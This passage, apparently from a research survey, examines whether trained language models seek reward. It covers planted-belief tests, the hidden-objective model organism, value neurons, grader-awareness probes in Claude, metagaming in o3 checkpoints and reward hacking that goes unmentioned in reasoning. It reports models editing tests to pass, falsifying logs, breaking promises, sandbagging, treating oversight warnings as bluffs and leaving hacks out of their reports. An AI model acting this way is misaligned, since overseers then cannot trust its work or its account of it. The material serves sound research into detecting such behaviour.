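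| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks, so that planted belief does not seem to have taught it to lie. Nearly all of the difference comes from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. Perhaps the late checkpoint had already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, so it learned nothing new from the documents.

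At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect this happened because all the documents discussed honesty, which made the model more likely to consider it regardless of who wanted it. Comparing the two copies removes any effect the documents share, so the small gap at the early checkpoint is still informative. However, the 40% is not a sign that the planted belief made the model less honest.

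The gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one on a task that pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports, so the result is less likely to depend on some peculiarity of the promise. These results are troubling because they suggest that the late checkpoint was honest mainly when it believed honesty would score well.

### Training that rewards cheating

As a further check, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to reward hack: gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which is from a different developer. Both were trained on coding tasks that rewarded programs for passing tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem.

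On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi did.

The planted documents never mentioned editing tests. A narrow habit of editing test files should not make a model respond to whether its grader rewards comprehensions, so the training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something more general about satisfying graders. The evidence is weaker for Kimi, whose gaps on the promise task were sometimes negative. The original gpt-oss-120b also had a 33-point gap, which is notable because it is a public release, not an intermediate checkpoint.

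### Exploiting biases that training never rewarded

An earlier experiment produced a related result in ordinary conversation. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in RLHF reward models and to hide that it did so. Four teams of people then tried to discover its aim. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the resulting model.

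The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing about 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then used DPO to make answers that exploited many biases more likely than answers that exploited few. They left five of the biases out of this stage and tried to remove every example in which one of those five could have applied.

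After DPO, the model exploited these five biases more often too. Strengthening separate habits cannot easily explain this, because no training example had rewarded those behaviours. The model had apparently learned something like "do what reward models prefer" and combined it with facts from the documents. One feature of its internal activity appeared when it exploited quite different biases, such as recommending films or adding a country's population in brackets, and also when it processed the documents describing the biases. This suggests a shared mechanism, though in the original Llama the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text.

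The experiment shows that a model can acquire a general aim of pleasing a reward model, but not that ordinary RLHF produces one. Sheshadri and colleagues generated many of the high-scoring answers by explicitly instructing the model to maximise its reward model score. An AI classifier determined the reward by counting the biases an answer exploited, and no human rated the answers. The result also depended on the training method, since supervised fine-tuning on the same high-scoring answers made the model exploit the five biases less often than before. The researchers suspect that their filter failed to remove some answers that could have exploited one of the five biases but did not, and that fine-tuning taught the model to copy this omission.

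Another experiment came closer to the contrastive design. It gave the model a news article about a new preference and varied whose preference it was. Llama followed the preference only slightly more often when the article attributed it to a reward model than to someone else, such as a mathematician. In a version of the organism based on Claude Haiku, this difference grew by 11 percentage points during training.

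### Whether the model remembers both preferences

The contrastive design works only if the model recalls the planted beliefs while working on a task. Every o3 checkpoint could reliably name the grader's preference when asked directly, but the checkpoints rarely mentioned it while solving problems. On the ten task sets that posed a moral or safety conflict, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, about 1% mentioned a planted preference at the early checkpoint, compared with 11% at the late one. The gap might therefore have grown because the late checkpoint recalled the documents more often, rather than because it was more inclined to satisfy the grader.

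Højmark and colleagues tested this by keeping only the answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The average gap in the grader's favour still grew, and the estimated probability that it grew was at least 99.7% in the comparison with each of the other parties. But on each of those ten task sets, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so this check uses little data. The gap also grew when the researchers compared answers with reasoning of similar length, and when they measured it in percentage points.

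A harder problem is that when the reasoning did mention a preference, it was almost always the grader's. In one published example, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentions that the grader likes single quotation marks but not that OpenAI's leaders like double ones, and the checkpoint uses single. This doesn't look like a decision to side with the grader against the leaders. Belief transfer is again a possible explanation, because a model that recalls only the grader's preference may assume that everyone else shares it. Training for reward may make the model more likely to recall the grader's preference, which would be a mild form of reward-seeking. That is still different from knowingly acting against the wishes of users or developers, as the late checkpoint did in a published example from the promise task.

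Graders may also come to mind more easily simply because they are closely associated with code. Højmark and colleagues suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected to code, but they have not run this comparison. They point out that the gap also rose on the tasks with moral and safety conflicts, although those tasks still required writing a program.

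A gap near zero would also be hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a new model might show no gap either because it isn't reward-seeking or because the documents didn't suit it.

### How deep planted beliefs go

The method also assumes that a model acts on a planted belief as it would on any other. Jose and Stastny (2026) give a reason for caution in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning, and approved more of its own hacks.

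Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. Such training can make a model misbehave much more widely, for example by using blackmail, but telling the model in its prompt during training that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this. Reading the documents did not prevent it. Misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. This suggests that the model had not deeply absorbed the same idea from the documents.

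The documents worked better when they created a new association. After training on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, models that learned to hack also adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that this kind of training can steer a model predictably when the association is new, but has unpredictable effects when it has to override an existing one.

A grader's preference about quotation marks is a new association for the model, so this finding is fairly reassuring about the style tests. It is less reassuring about honesty, because a model already has many associations with lying and with what its developers want, and the documents may not have changed all of them. The comparison isn't exact, because Jose and Stastny studied how planted beliefs affected the outcome of later training, whereas the contrastive test measures behaviour right after the model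 has seen the documents, when even a fairly shallow belief might be enough to change it.

### Which explanations remain

A large gap between the two copies is hard to explain by learned habits alone, since neither copy was rewarded for using the style its grader supposedly preferred. The gap is weaker evidence against a conditioned predictor, because the condition it learned may refer to the grader, and new facts about the grader would then change which style fits that condition.

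*11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking* acknowledges that the test also cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal. It proposes changing a different belief, about whether graders have any power over the model's long-term goals. A model that uses approval as a means should stop seeking a grader's approval if it believes the grader has no such power.

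The results also don't show whether these models look ahead, because a model can choose the quotation mark that its grader prefers without predicting how the program will end.

### The same test with human raters

Højmark and colleagues claim to have measured reward-seeking only on the tasks they used. They suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most aware of what earns a reward in conversation, so a coding test could miss its reward-seeking.

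To test whether a model learns to seek human approval, researchers would train it with RLHF on people's comparisons alone, save checkpoints along the way, and give two copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs. One copy might learn that raters prefer numbered lists and users prefer paragraphs, and the other the reverse. Both would then answer ordinary questions that suit either format, and researchers would measure how much more often they use the format they believe raters prefer than the one they believe users prefer. This difference should grow between checkpoints if RLHF teaches the model to seek its raters' approval, and stay about the same if RLHF only builds habits.

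Belief transfer would be harder to avoid here than in the coding tests, because raters and users are both people and a model could reasonably expect them to like the same things. The documents would have to give a convincing reason why raters and users differ, such as company guidelines that paid raters must follow. Pairs that leave out the raters, such as users against the company's leadership, would show whether the model had merely become more responsive to people in general.

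The same design could test whether a model is flattering the user or pursuing a high rating. One copy of the model would be taught that raters reward corrections although users prefer agreement, and the other would be taught that raters reward agreement although users prefer corrections. Both copies would then respond to the user who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. If the model aims at the rating, the first copy would correct this user more often than the second, whereas if it has a habit of agreeing, both would flatter the user equally often.

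Searches up to December 2026 found no published attempt at such a test on a model trained only on human ratings. The hidden-objective model organism is the closest in subject, because its documents describe what RLHF reward models score highly. However, its own reward came from a classifier that counted biases.

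## Internal and spoken signs that a model tracks its score

Planting beliefs in a model requires further training. Researchers can also, without changing the weights, look for signs that a model tracks its score, either in its internal activity or in the reasoning it writes before answering.

A model might estimate how well it is doing, represent that it is being graded, or reason about what the grader wants, and any of these could look like a sign that it tracks its score. A student can sense that an essay is going badly without thinking of the examiner, and can know that the essay is for an exam without writing it differently. Reasoning about what the grader wants is closest to reward-seeking, but it counts as reward-seeking only if it changes what the model does.

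### An estimate of success

A policy that matched the exact solution of the RLHF objective would choose tokens as if it had computed the lookahead value of every partial answer. It would not have to store those values, because its choice of token depends only on how the options compare. If the values of all continuations of an answer rose by the same amount, the answer's lookahead value would rise too, but the token probabilities would stay the same.

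In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a stored value, which they define as the probability that the model will reach the correct answer if it continues from a given partial answer. They trained a probe on the model's activity at a single layer to estimate this value. Training pushed the probe's estimate after each token to match its estimate after the next one, and its last estimate to match the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one).

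Xu and colleagues then disconnected the inputs that the probe relied on least. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe did about as well with fewer than 1% of its inputs as with all of them. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, where a neuron is one of the numbers that make up a layer's activity. They found such neurons in models from several developers, on tests of maths, science, coding and following instructions.

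Before the model wrote anything, the probe could roughly predict whether its answer would be correct. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the probe ranked them correctly 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two tests. But ranking the questions by length was right 62% of the time, and it worked better than the probe for the smallest model. The early estimate may therefore partly reflect how hard the question looks, which requires no forecast of the answer. At the end of the response, the probe ranked the questions correctly more than 80% of the time in most cases.

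There is better evidence that some neurons track the model's progress through an answer. Xu and colleagues split solutions into paragraphs and had the model finish each solution several times from every break. If 30% of the endings written from just before a paragraph are correct, and 80% of those written from just after it, the paragraph has raised the chance of a correct answer by 0.5. Xu and colleagues call the neurons that track these changes dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal errors in predicting reward. In one solution with an unpromising start, the activity of such a neuron peaked when the model found the key step. In another solution, it dropped where the reasoning went wrong. The probe for these neurons was trained and tested only on paragraphs that changed the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.3, so it may not detect smaller changes.

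Xu and colleagues also used this probe to choose the next step from four candidates. Accuracy on competition maths problems averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. Choosing by implicit reward, which measures how much likelier training had made each step, gave only 63.5%. At the exact optimum, a step's implicit reward equals the change in lookahead value, so this poor result suggests that real policies are some way from the optimum. However, the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on measured progress.

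### What happens without the value neurons

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Xu and colleagues tested whether the value neurons matter by setting 1% of the neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero. Accuracy on the maths problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left accuracy between 73.4% and 77.0%. Zeroing neurons that a similar probe used to predict the next token did not harm accuracy either.

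The damage was mostly to reasoning. The figures below are for removing the value neurons from the second layer.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| School arithmetic | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| Factual recall (EntityQuestions) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary. The neurons they removed may overlap with those whose activity is unusually large, and removing such neurons could disrupt a network regardless of what information they carry. Factual answers are also only a few words long, so a model might still get them right after damage that would make it fail a long calculation. A more informative experiment would raise or lower the estimate slightly and check whether the model abandons a line of reasoning earlier or later than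 usual.

The reward in this work is correctness, not human approval. The two differ when raters accept a wrong answer, so a test for approval would apply the same probe to convincing errors. The value neurons would be tracking approval if they predicted good ratings for those errors, and correctness if they predicted failure.

It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning created these neurons. Xu and colleagues compared two models that different groups had trained from the same base model. Their value neurons overlapped far more than expected by chance, so both models may have inherited them from the base model. A base model could use a value estimate to predict text, because a proof that is going wrong tends to continue differently from one that is going well.

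### Signs of a grader inside Claude

A model can estimate its chance of success without representing the grader. Anthropic looked for a representation of the grader and published the results in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The tests covered only coding tasks used in training, and they used a somewhat different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity at one token into a short description in English. For each training episode, the researchers checked whether the descriptions for 50 random tokens of the model's output mentioned a grader. A Claude model then read these descriptions in context and decided whether the model being trained was aware of a grader without saying so. It called the awareness nominal if the model being trained only registered that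 a grader existed, and exploitative if that model was considering how the grader would interpret its actions.

Most of the awareness was nominal. Both nominal and exploitative awareness were more common in environments that Anthropic had classified as high-risk, meaning that a model could plausibly raise its reward by exploiting an AI grader. Exploitative awareness hardly ever appeared elsewhere.

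In one example from Mythos 5, a code repository's history contained the finished solution to the task, and nothing in the task forbade looking at it. In its reasoning, the model identified the task as graded, copied a detail from the solution and defended the choice as ordinary engineering. Its report to the user did not mention the solution. The tool added to this written record by describing, at the point where the model justified its choice, a need for the reasoning to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader.

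The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and sampling 50 tokens per episode raises the chance that an episode contains one. If the tool wrongly mentioned a grader at one token in a thousand, about 5% of episodes would contain a false mention before the second check. Comparisons between environments are therefore more reliable than the rate in any one of them.

As a further check, Anthropic built probes from pairs of prompts. One prompt said that the assistant was writing code, and the other added, for example, that this was a training episode and that an AI judge would grade the style. The difference in the model's activity between the two prompts gives a direction that should represent being graded. Activity was closer to these directions in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, it was also closer in episodes that the first tool had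 marked as aware than in other episodes. This agreement makes it unlikely that the first tool's findings were pure invention, though both methods might be responding to prompts that resemble exam questions.

Awareness also grew during training in the high-risk environments, and the nominal form grew more than the exploitative one. A separate monitor checked only the model's written reasoning for references to nonexistent instructions. It flagged more episodes as training went on, but far fewer than the internal tool did.

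Awareness might grow during training because it accompanies something else that earns reward, so its growth does not prove that awareness itself was rewarded. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for separately measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

### Steering the model away from its grader

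To test whether the representation affects what the model writes, Anthropic next steered the model away from three directions, one for being graded and two for exploiting an AI judge. The steering was weak enough that output quality barely suffered. As a control, Anthropic also used an unrelated direction, taken from the difference between a sentence about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

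Anthropic counted three habits the model often showed in coding tasks: presenting minor decisions as judgement calls, pointing out its own good conduct, and announcing that it was following the user's instructions. Steering the model away from the grader made all three less common. It also lowered the model's reward for its behaviour, most of all when the steering direction referred specifically to a style that exploits an AI judge. The code seemed to change little, though Anthropic did not measure this.

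So the representation influences the model, at least in how it presents its work. This counts against the simplest version of the habit account, in which the network doesn't use any information about a grader. But a habit can depend on a cue, and training may have taught the model to announce its obedience whenever a task looks graded, just as the simulated therapist learned to encourage users whose favourite colour was red. Steering would then stop the habit by removing the cue, even if the model had no belief about what graders like. Planted beliefs are a better test because they change what the model thinks the grader prefers while leaving it just as aware of being graded.

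Anthropic's results outside training also fit a habit that depends on cues. In transcripts of the company's internal use, the model showed little awareness of a grader, so something about the training environments seems to trigger that awareness. The researchers then made some training prompts more like real use by rewriting the user's message and adding parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but awareness of the grader decreased only modestly. If that awareness were the only cause of the habits, such a small decrease should have had little effect on them, so other features of the training prompts must also trigger them.

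Anthropic does not think these findings should raise concern about the model's aims, and it saw no serious increase in bad behaviour when it suppressed the grader representation. It acknowledges that it did not directly test whether awareness of a grader makes a model more likely to exploit its tasks. Testing this would require steering the model towards the idea of a grader and checking whether it cheats more.

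### Reasoning about the grader in o3

Some models also write openly about their graders. In work related to its collaboration with Apollo Research, OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario the model has been given. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and its guess about the grader can be wrong.

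One of OpenAI's tests gives the model an impossible programming task and checks whether it claims to have completed it. A late checkpoint of o3 reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer and whether they would catch its workaround. In another test, it had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had earlier submitted in private. It considered changing them, then reasoned that a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions. In another run of this test, it wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

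OpenAI compared checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, the share of answers in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same. The model also increasingly searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there, and it developed its own vocabulary. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, but later they often referred to some unseen source of oversight.

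More metagaming did not necessarily mean worse behaviour. In the test with the safety board, the model considered more and more ideas about what might be rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions (those its developers would not want) ended close to where it began. The later safety training had mixed effects. The table compares the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
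|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large drop in the log test is hard to interpret because the model may have learned either to keep honest logs for good reasons or to stop writing about its grader. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these apart.

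The test of deliberate underperformance includes a control. In the main version, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will prevent its deployment, while in the control, scoring below the threshold will. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training only in the main version, where the model has a reason to do badly. This reasoning therefore depends on the task's incentives and is not just a phrase the model repeats in every test.

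Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between OpenAI staff and the company's coding tool, Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. These figures come from different models and include only cases that the model put into words.

### An instruction and a hint about reward

Elaborate tests are hard to interpret because a model may be reasoning about whether the scenario is real. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test on the same o3 checkpoints. The prompt gives a direct instruction but also hints that an odd number will earn reward. The gaming rate is how often the model gives an odd number when the hint favours one.

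The late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. The model was not simply acting on anything conspicuous, because the name of the hinted quantity mattered. It did not follow the hint when the prompt described the quantity as a cost or a loss, and over training it increasingly followed hints about a "score" or a "grade" as well as a "reward". The researchers also wrote the hint in a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable, and the late checkpoint worked out the code by reasoning alone and then followed the hint.

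Plain statements from the developers reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it. It also sometimes did so when told that nearly all responses would be checked, or that a human would read its reasoning after any violation. In some of those cases, it concluded in its reasoning that the threat was a bluff because there was too much data for anyone to review.

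The environment's designers point out a weakness in it: writing a consequence into a prompt does not make the model believe it. The gaming rate therefore measures which interpretation of a strange prompt the model tends towards, and how that tendency changes over training. Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into the model instead of stating them because of this same problem.

### What the reasoning might mean

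Training may have made o3 want reward. That would fit the effort it put into decoding the hint and its persistence after the developers had said what they wanted. It would also explain why the reasoning increased in many unrelated tests, since wanting reward would be relevant to all of them.

Another possibility is that the model imitates people in its pretraining data. Students write about what an examiner is looking for, and the internet has many discussions of how AI models are tested and how they cheat. Across five of OpenAI's alignment tests, o3 mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research studies AI safety, but the model seemed to use the name for almost anything connected with deception or evaluation. It was apparently drawing on texts about AI safety to interpret its situation. Imitation alone does not explain why such reasoning increased during training, or why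 the model began to use odd words such as "scoreboard" for it. But reinforcement learning could have strengthened an imitated pattern that happened to score well, in which case the pattern would be a learned habit that originated in pretraining.

The least alarming reading is that the model is sensibly trying to work out what the task is for, as a competent reader of any prompt would. A person given an instruction with a stray note about grading would be puzzled too, and the model is often right that it is being tested. On this reading, it misbehaves because it guesses wrong about what people intend. One of the researchers who studied o3 reports that it often justified a misaligned action by concluding that its developers wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough.

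This reading fits poorly with the results from the clearest prompts. A model that was only trying to work out what its developers intended should stop following the hint once they have told it not to. The late checkpoint did not always stop, although a model that treats every statement as a possible part of the test might still doubt the instruction. The planted-belief experiments are again more informative. A coding model that was only trying to understand its task should give at least as much weight to what users like as to what the grader likes, and the late o3 checkpoint leaned towards the grader. That result might still partly reflect which preference the model happened to recall.

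Even people who agree that o3 was seeking reward disagree about why. A common reaction inside the research effort was that the late checkpoint was seeking only the reward for its current task, which would be less worrying than a hidden long-term goal. The researcher who reported the "cunning" remarks disagrees and thinks the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is". When a commenter on the toy environment objected that a model with a hidden goal would be foolish to cheat so openly, the researcher replied that the model had been through no safety training, so open cheating had never been penalized, and that it might correctly expect that cheating in a toy test would not lead to expensive retraining. The model's reasoning was also too convoluted to settle the question. The researcher does not think this model was pursuing a coherent long-term plan, but only because it was not capable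 enough.

Redwood Research's proposed "honest test" would have the same problem, because a model that suspects several layers of bluff would not believe an offer of control over its own reward.

### When the reasoning stops mentioning the cheating

All of these readings rely on what the model wrote, which can leave out what matters. Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks that use software tools and offer natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the function that scores the result. The models took such shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Thaman found an explicit rationale in the reasoning in 72% of these episodes and none in the other 28%.

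Training can make the omissions more common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small run that did not contribute to any released model. During the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

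A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen mentions of cheating fall by more than half and might have concluded that the training was working. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline.

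Training could have made the model cheat silently without the model ever deciding to hide anything. Suppose it cheats in two equally successful attempts and mentions the cheating in only one. If training penalises only the attempt that mentions it, the update makes silent cheating relatively more likely. Repeated updates could produce what looks like concealment, even in a model that has no representation of being watched. The rise in silent hacks is therefore good evidence that the written record became less reliable, but it does little to show that the model was trying to deceive its grader.

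Anthropic has also trained against written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT), though by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for letting this happen more than once. Redwood warns that developers may then miss when a model games its training, or see the bad behaviour but wrongly think it was unintentional. The next model could inherit the problem if developers use the affected model's reasoning to start its training. Redwood adds that Anthropic relied little on written reasoning in its own risk assessment.

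Reasoning that mentions reward can also be misleading. A model may discuss several theories about its grader and then do what it would have done anyway. This is one possible explanation for why o3's misaligned actions in the safety-board test did not increase along with its metagaming. A stated motive is more credible if changing it changes the action, but the evidence then comes more from the intervention than from what the model said.

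### What probes and steering can show

Internal measurements avoid some of these problems because a probe can find a representation of the grader even when the model doesn't write about the grader. But the model may make little use of that representation, as with the rhyme information that probes found at the line break.

Failing to find a representation is also weak evidence that none exists. Anthropic tried and failed to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into separate features, much as Lindsey and colleagues did in the rhyme experiment. Either the autoencoders had no suitable features or the researchers failed to recognise them. Anthropic suspects the concept is too complex for this method because it combines several simpler ones.

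Steering can show that a direction in the model's activity affects its behaviour, but researchers may be wrong about what the direction stands for. OpenAI steered o3 along the difference between prompts about evaluation and prompts about deployment. Some behaviour improved and some got worse, depending on the test. In some tests, steering either way removed the misaligned actions. If the direction had controlled the belief "this is a test", steering in opposite ways should have had opposite effects. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the distinction between evaluation and deployment is not the one o3 uses.

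Steering can also have unintended effects, such as disrupting the model's understanding of the game in the chess test. A fall in reward is especially ambiguous, because almost any damage to a model lowers its score. Anthropic's result is more convincing than most because the steering was weak, the three habits changed as expected, and the most specific direction had the largest effect on reward. Still, a direction drawn from prompts about pleasing a judge might also represent formality or care over presentation, and a control based on trains would not reveal that.

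Combining steering with planted beliefs could distinguish reward-seeking from a cued habit. Researchers would plant in one copy of a model the belief that its grader prefers list comprehensions, and in another copy the belief that the grader prefers loops. They would then steer both copies by strengthening their representation of the grader. If the model uses its beliefs about the grader to choose a style, the first copy should write more comprehensions and the second fewer. If the representation only triggers a habit, both copies should change in the same way.
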